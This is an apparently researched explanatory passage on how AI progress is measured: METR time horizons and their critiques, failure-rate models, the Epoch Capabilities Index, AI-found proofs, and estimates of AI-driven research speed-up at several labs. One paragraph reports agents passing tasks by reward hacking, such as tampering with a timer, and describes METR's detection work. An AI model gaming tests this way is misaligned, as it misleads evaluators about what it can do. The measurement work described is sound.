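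The human times are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in those times. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

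A more basic complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Kwa's team scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Models had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so within METR's collection, messiness lowered performance without slowing its growth. Even the messiest of these tasks are much cleaner than most research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and growing more slowly.

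AI companies may also be training on the kinds of task that METR measures. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that *Time Horizon 1.0* had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of late 2025, and that most were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning exercises. OpenAI had openly worked on both. The post doesn't accuse companies of trying to raise their scores on METR's chart. Success on one or two extra tasks could lengthen a model's measured time horizon considerably, though the gain might not carry over to other work. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which protects against memorized answers but not against practice on similar problems. Its January collection was larger, so each long task counted for less.

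Agents can also pass a task by reward hacking, for example by tampering with the timer when asked to speed up a program. METR searches for such cheating with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. In January it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. The longest horizons depend on relatively few tasks, so a reviewer's decision about a handful of attempts can change the estimate considerably.

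### Do errors come at a constant rate?

METR's logistic curve describes how often agents succeed but does not explain why they fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same curve to mathematical programming puzzles and calls it a convenient form rather than a mechanism.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considered a simple mechanism. It resembles LeCun's argument about compounding error, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of a task, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

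p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, now a half-life. The 80% horizon is then h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this predicts 19 minutes, against the 15 that METR reported. The table compares the half-life model with METR's curve for a horizon of 59 minutes and a β of 1.

| Task length | Success, half-life model | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.8% | 98.3% |
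| 15 minutes | 83.8% | 79.7% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| 4 hours | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 10.9% |

The two are hard to tell apart for tasks of up to an hour, but they give very different odds of success for a full day's work. Later measurements fit the half-life model poorly. METR first put the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour for 80%. A half-life of 14.5 hours implies an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours. The gap is large, although both of METR's estimates were very uncertain and it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting soon afterwards.

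A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same gap even if agents didn't become more reliable as they work. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on the easy half of tasks and 10 minutes on the hard half. It completes 93.3% of the easy one-hour tasks and 1.6% of the hard ones, an average of 47.4%. For two-hour tasks, the average is 43.5%. The average success rate falls by 53 percentage points over the first hour and by only 4 over the second, even though the failure rate within each group is constant.

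Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these effects, since a task that an agent fails every time is probably of the hard kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes an anonymous submission that used METR's repeated attempts in this way. Its analysis uses Weibull curves, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is

exp(−(t/c)^k),

where c is a constant. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. After correcting for differences between tasks, the submission found values above 1.

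A rising failure rate could mean that agents get worse during a task, perhaps because mistakes accumulate, or that longer tasks have harder steps. If difficulty grows with length as t^b, only the sum k + b can be estimated from the data. A measured value of 1.3 could come from k = 1.3 with equally difficult steps (b = 0), or from a constant failure rate (k = 1) with b = 0.3. METR's records contain only the final outcome of each attempt, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

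Researchers control every step of an artificial task, so they can test the same steps in shorter and longer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* does this with generated tasks and finds that steps a model can do become harder for it inside a longer task. It also cites an experiment in which combining independent sub-tasks made models less accurate on each one. The constant rate in LeCun's and Ord's formulas therefore looks wrong, and in some settings too optimistic. Still, horizons have grown from minutes to days, so whatever makes long tasks harder has not stopped newer models from completing them.

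### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons use a familiar unit, but every new task needs a human completion time. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index gives up that unit, which lets it combine many benchmarks into one scale, as Nguyen and Fithian note. The index uses the same family of statistical methods as their study. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together.

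In a simplified version, a model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(D − C)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. An easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 4.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

On the easy benchmark alone, the second model seems 26 points better, and any stronger model would look the same as the second. The hard benchmark separates strong models but gives little information about weak ones. Once some models have taken both, the index can place all the models on one scale, including models from different years that never took the same test. This works around the saturation of older tests such as MMLU.

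Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. GPT-4 scores below 130. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The record is 24 points above GPT-5, which was 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two gains took about the same length of time.

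The points have no meaning outside the index, so a score of 174 can't be converted into hours of work or a list of jobs. A model that is good at everything can also get the same score as one that is excellent at mathematics but unreliable at following instructions. The two models at the top of the index were among those that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tested them.

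## From finishing tasks to doing research

A task that takes a person a working week is still only one part of a research project. Someone also has to choose the question, design a test or plan an approach, and judge what the result means. By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they wrote much of the code at leading AI companies. The evidence is much weaker that they can choose good questions or judge results that no computer can check.

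### Two proofs from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν, a density of 1 and an outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The term (u·∇)u describes the flow carrying itself along, which can concentrate fast motion in smaller and smaller regions. The term ν∇²u describes friction, which spreads the motion out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or that it can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

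On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. A computer checked every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agents, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

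The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The dispute matters for judging what the agents achieved, because finding a promising method is often the hardest part of a proof. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that blow-up can happen with no outside force.

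The proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns how hard certain formulas are to calculate. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, each formula has n! terms, one for each way of picking n entries with no two in the same row or column. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that needs about n³ operations. For a 20 × 20 grid, the shortcut takes roughly 8,000 operations, although the formula has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. Nobody had found a similar shortcut for the permanent, and since the late 1970s computer scientists had suspected that none exists.

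VP is roughly the class of formulas for which the number of additions and multiplications needed grows no faster than a fixed power of n. VNP is a wider class, and the permanent is among its hardest members, so a proof that the permanent lies outside VP shows that the two classes differ. Anthropic released such a proof, written by AI, on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI followed with another. Both have versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

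In September Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, objected that results of this kind were less novel than reported. The dispute over where the Navier–Stokes method came from gives their objection some support in that case, but the objection fits the later results poorly. Nobody had a proof about the permanent, so no training text contained one. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

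A proof can be new even if it combines known techniques, as most human proofs do. But people had posed all of these questions long before, and had agreed on what would count as an answer. The proofs are therefore excellent evidence that AI can find and carry out an argument, but they tell us very little about whether it can choose a problem.

### Experiments that a computer can score

A computer can often score machine-learning experiments, although the field has few proofs. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave seven research problems to AI agents and 61 human experts. One problem was to make a training program run faster, and another was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. The team scaled the scores so that the starting code earned 0 and a strong reference solution earned 1.

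| Time allowed | Best agents' score compared with people's |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | About four times as high |
| 8 hours | Slightly lower |
| 32 hours, divided among several attempts | About half as high |

The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, both from 2024, and could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which probably explains their early lead. People gained much more from extra time, which suggests they were better at building on what they learned. RE-Bench also supplied the questions and the measures of success, so neither the agents nor the human experts had to come up with them.

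Models have since become far better at such work. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup depends partly on how slow the original code was, so a 52-fold gain on this test doesn't mean that research as a whole goes 52 times faster.

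### What researchers delegate at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the most detailed account of how the company's own researchers use agents, reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers had also begun to ask agents for help they used to seek from colleagues. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for fixing broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

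The company sorted this work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the text they produced. That share may understate how much they contribute to planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and can redirect months of work. But OpenAI says people still set its priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

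Over the six months to July, researchers also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) therefore estimates how often agents completed tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, twice the share in March. Across types of work, their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent monitoring a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong, while serving code has to work with a large existing system.

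These figures allow a rough comparison with time horizons, the task lengths at which METR predicts that agents succeed at a given rate. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
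| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation suggests that agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The estimate is crude, because the curve is drawn through only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data.

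### How far benchmarks overstate real work

The writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared them with success rates inside companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that, with 80% reliability, agents could do only about 12 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

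Naam considers three replies: that the index may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The first has some merit, because index points have no fixed value in hours and Naam had to convert them. The second is hard to test because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose that 15% of requests are like this and that METR's curve, with β at 1, describes the rest. An agent's 50% horizon then falls from h to 0.7h, but its 80% horizon falls from h/4 to h/16, because 0.85/0.8 − 1 = 1/16. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them all.

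The gap is still large at 50% success. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. Familiarity with the project could account for much of this difference. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, who took up to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on problems from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, OpenAI would count the same task as much shorter than METR would.

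Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as hours of an employee's work. Another reason, according to the LessWrong post *Benchmarking Real Work*, is that benchmarks include too few tasks that are hard to grade. But Naam's claim that agents are improving far more slowly than forecast depends on which success rate is used. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's benchmark horizon has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would slow the growth in measured success.

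### Whether people can tell how much AI helps

One experiment gives good reason to distrust workers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

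The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects unusually well and used tools from early 2025, so the result doesn't apply to all programming. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent working alone on 18 tasks from the same kind of project. The agent's changes passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none was ready for a maintainer to accept without further work. Fixing problems like these takes some of the time that AI saves.

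In February 2026 METR reported newer data. Returning programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so AI may have had no effect. The true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes randomized trials harder to run.

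The gap between believed and measured speed-ups matters for claims about Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, and argues that this is very unlikely. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging such speed-ups.

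Productivity can also be measured by counting output, which doesn't rely on memory. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic and Google

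A better measure is how quickly a company's models improve. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but had become less confident of this because its tests were close to saturation. Anthropic then gave METR extensive access to internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

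METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

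Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. The public case depends largely on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic also redacted the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the public graph and found that it also fits a single large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. One unusually good training run could produce such a jump, while a lasting change of pace is more likely to come from a change in how the company does research.

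If the doubling is real, each researcher's work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power as well as better methods. If methods normally supply half the improvement, and growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
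2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If discoveries depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, they grow with the square root of labour. Two to three times as many discoveries then require four to nine times as much labour.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's estimate is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

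Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelvefold, but the trial of programmers is a reason not to treat their agreement as strong confirmation. The result also depends heavily on the second step. If methods have to improve three times as fast, the necessary increase in labour is about 5-fold if labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39-fold if the exponent is 0.3. Anthropic's public data don't show which exponent is right.

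Naam and Cotra disagree less than their titles suggest. An agent that fails most long tasks can still greatly speed up a researcher who runs several at once, discards the failures and corrects the near misses. A high failure rate is a much bigger problem for a company that wants to replace its researchers than for one that wants to help them.

Cotra also notes that, on a simple extrapolation, faster research could keep compounding and lead to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, taking the findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain in labour, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later, once researchers have more ideas than they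 can test.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The October statement deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, but AI could have contributed to Google's gains without changing their overall rate.

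OpenAI's base models also appear to have started improving faster in early 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of them on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. More computing power, better data and better methods can all lower the loss, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

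### How earlier forecasts did

Most people had expected slower progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

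That record is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, including Aschenbrenner's that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. But FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, so progress on them may not carry over to the rest of research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately worked on.

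### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR has begun to test parts of research that no program can grade. In September 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on an open-ended research task, which also required a written report, and on a benchmark of conceptual argument (METR, 2026). In November Kinniment and colleagues published a wider set of results on abilities relevant to AI research.

In one of the November tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Accounts differ on whether any of the designs was useful. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

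Designing an evaluation is a fair test of research judgement. The designer has to decide which ability matters, find a task that requires it, and anticipate how a model might pass without having it. A design can be well written and technically sound without measuring anything useful. METR's staff are demanding judges because they design evaluations for a living, and a person new to the field might do no better than a model. To show that models lack something human researchers have, METR would need to have outside researchers attempt the same task and score their designs blind.

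The philosophical task does have a human comparison, so it is clearer evidence of a weakness. It also tests a skill researchers use constantly, deciding whether an argument supports its conclusion when no experiment can settle the matter. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized the interpretation of GPT-4's exam scores in 2023, welcomed the new tasks and told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended work was no surprise.

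Models are improving at loosely defined work when the result is code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These tasks take some judgement because the agent has to work out what the user wants, but it can run the program and see what happens. Someone choosing a research question may wait years for comparable feedback, and none of these tests measures how well a model would choose one.
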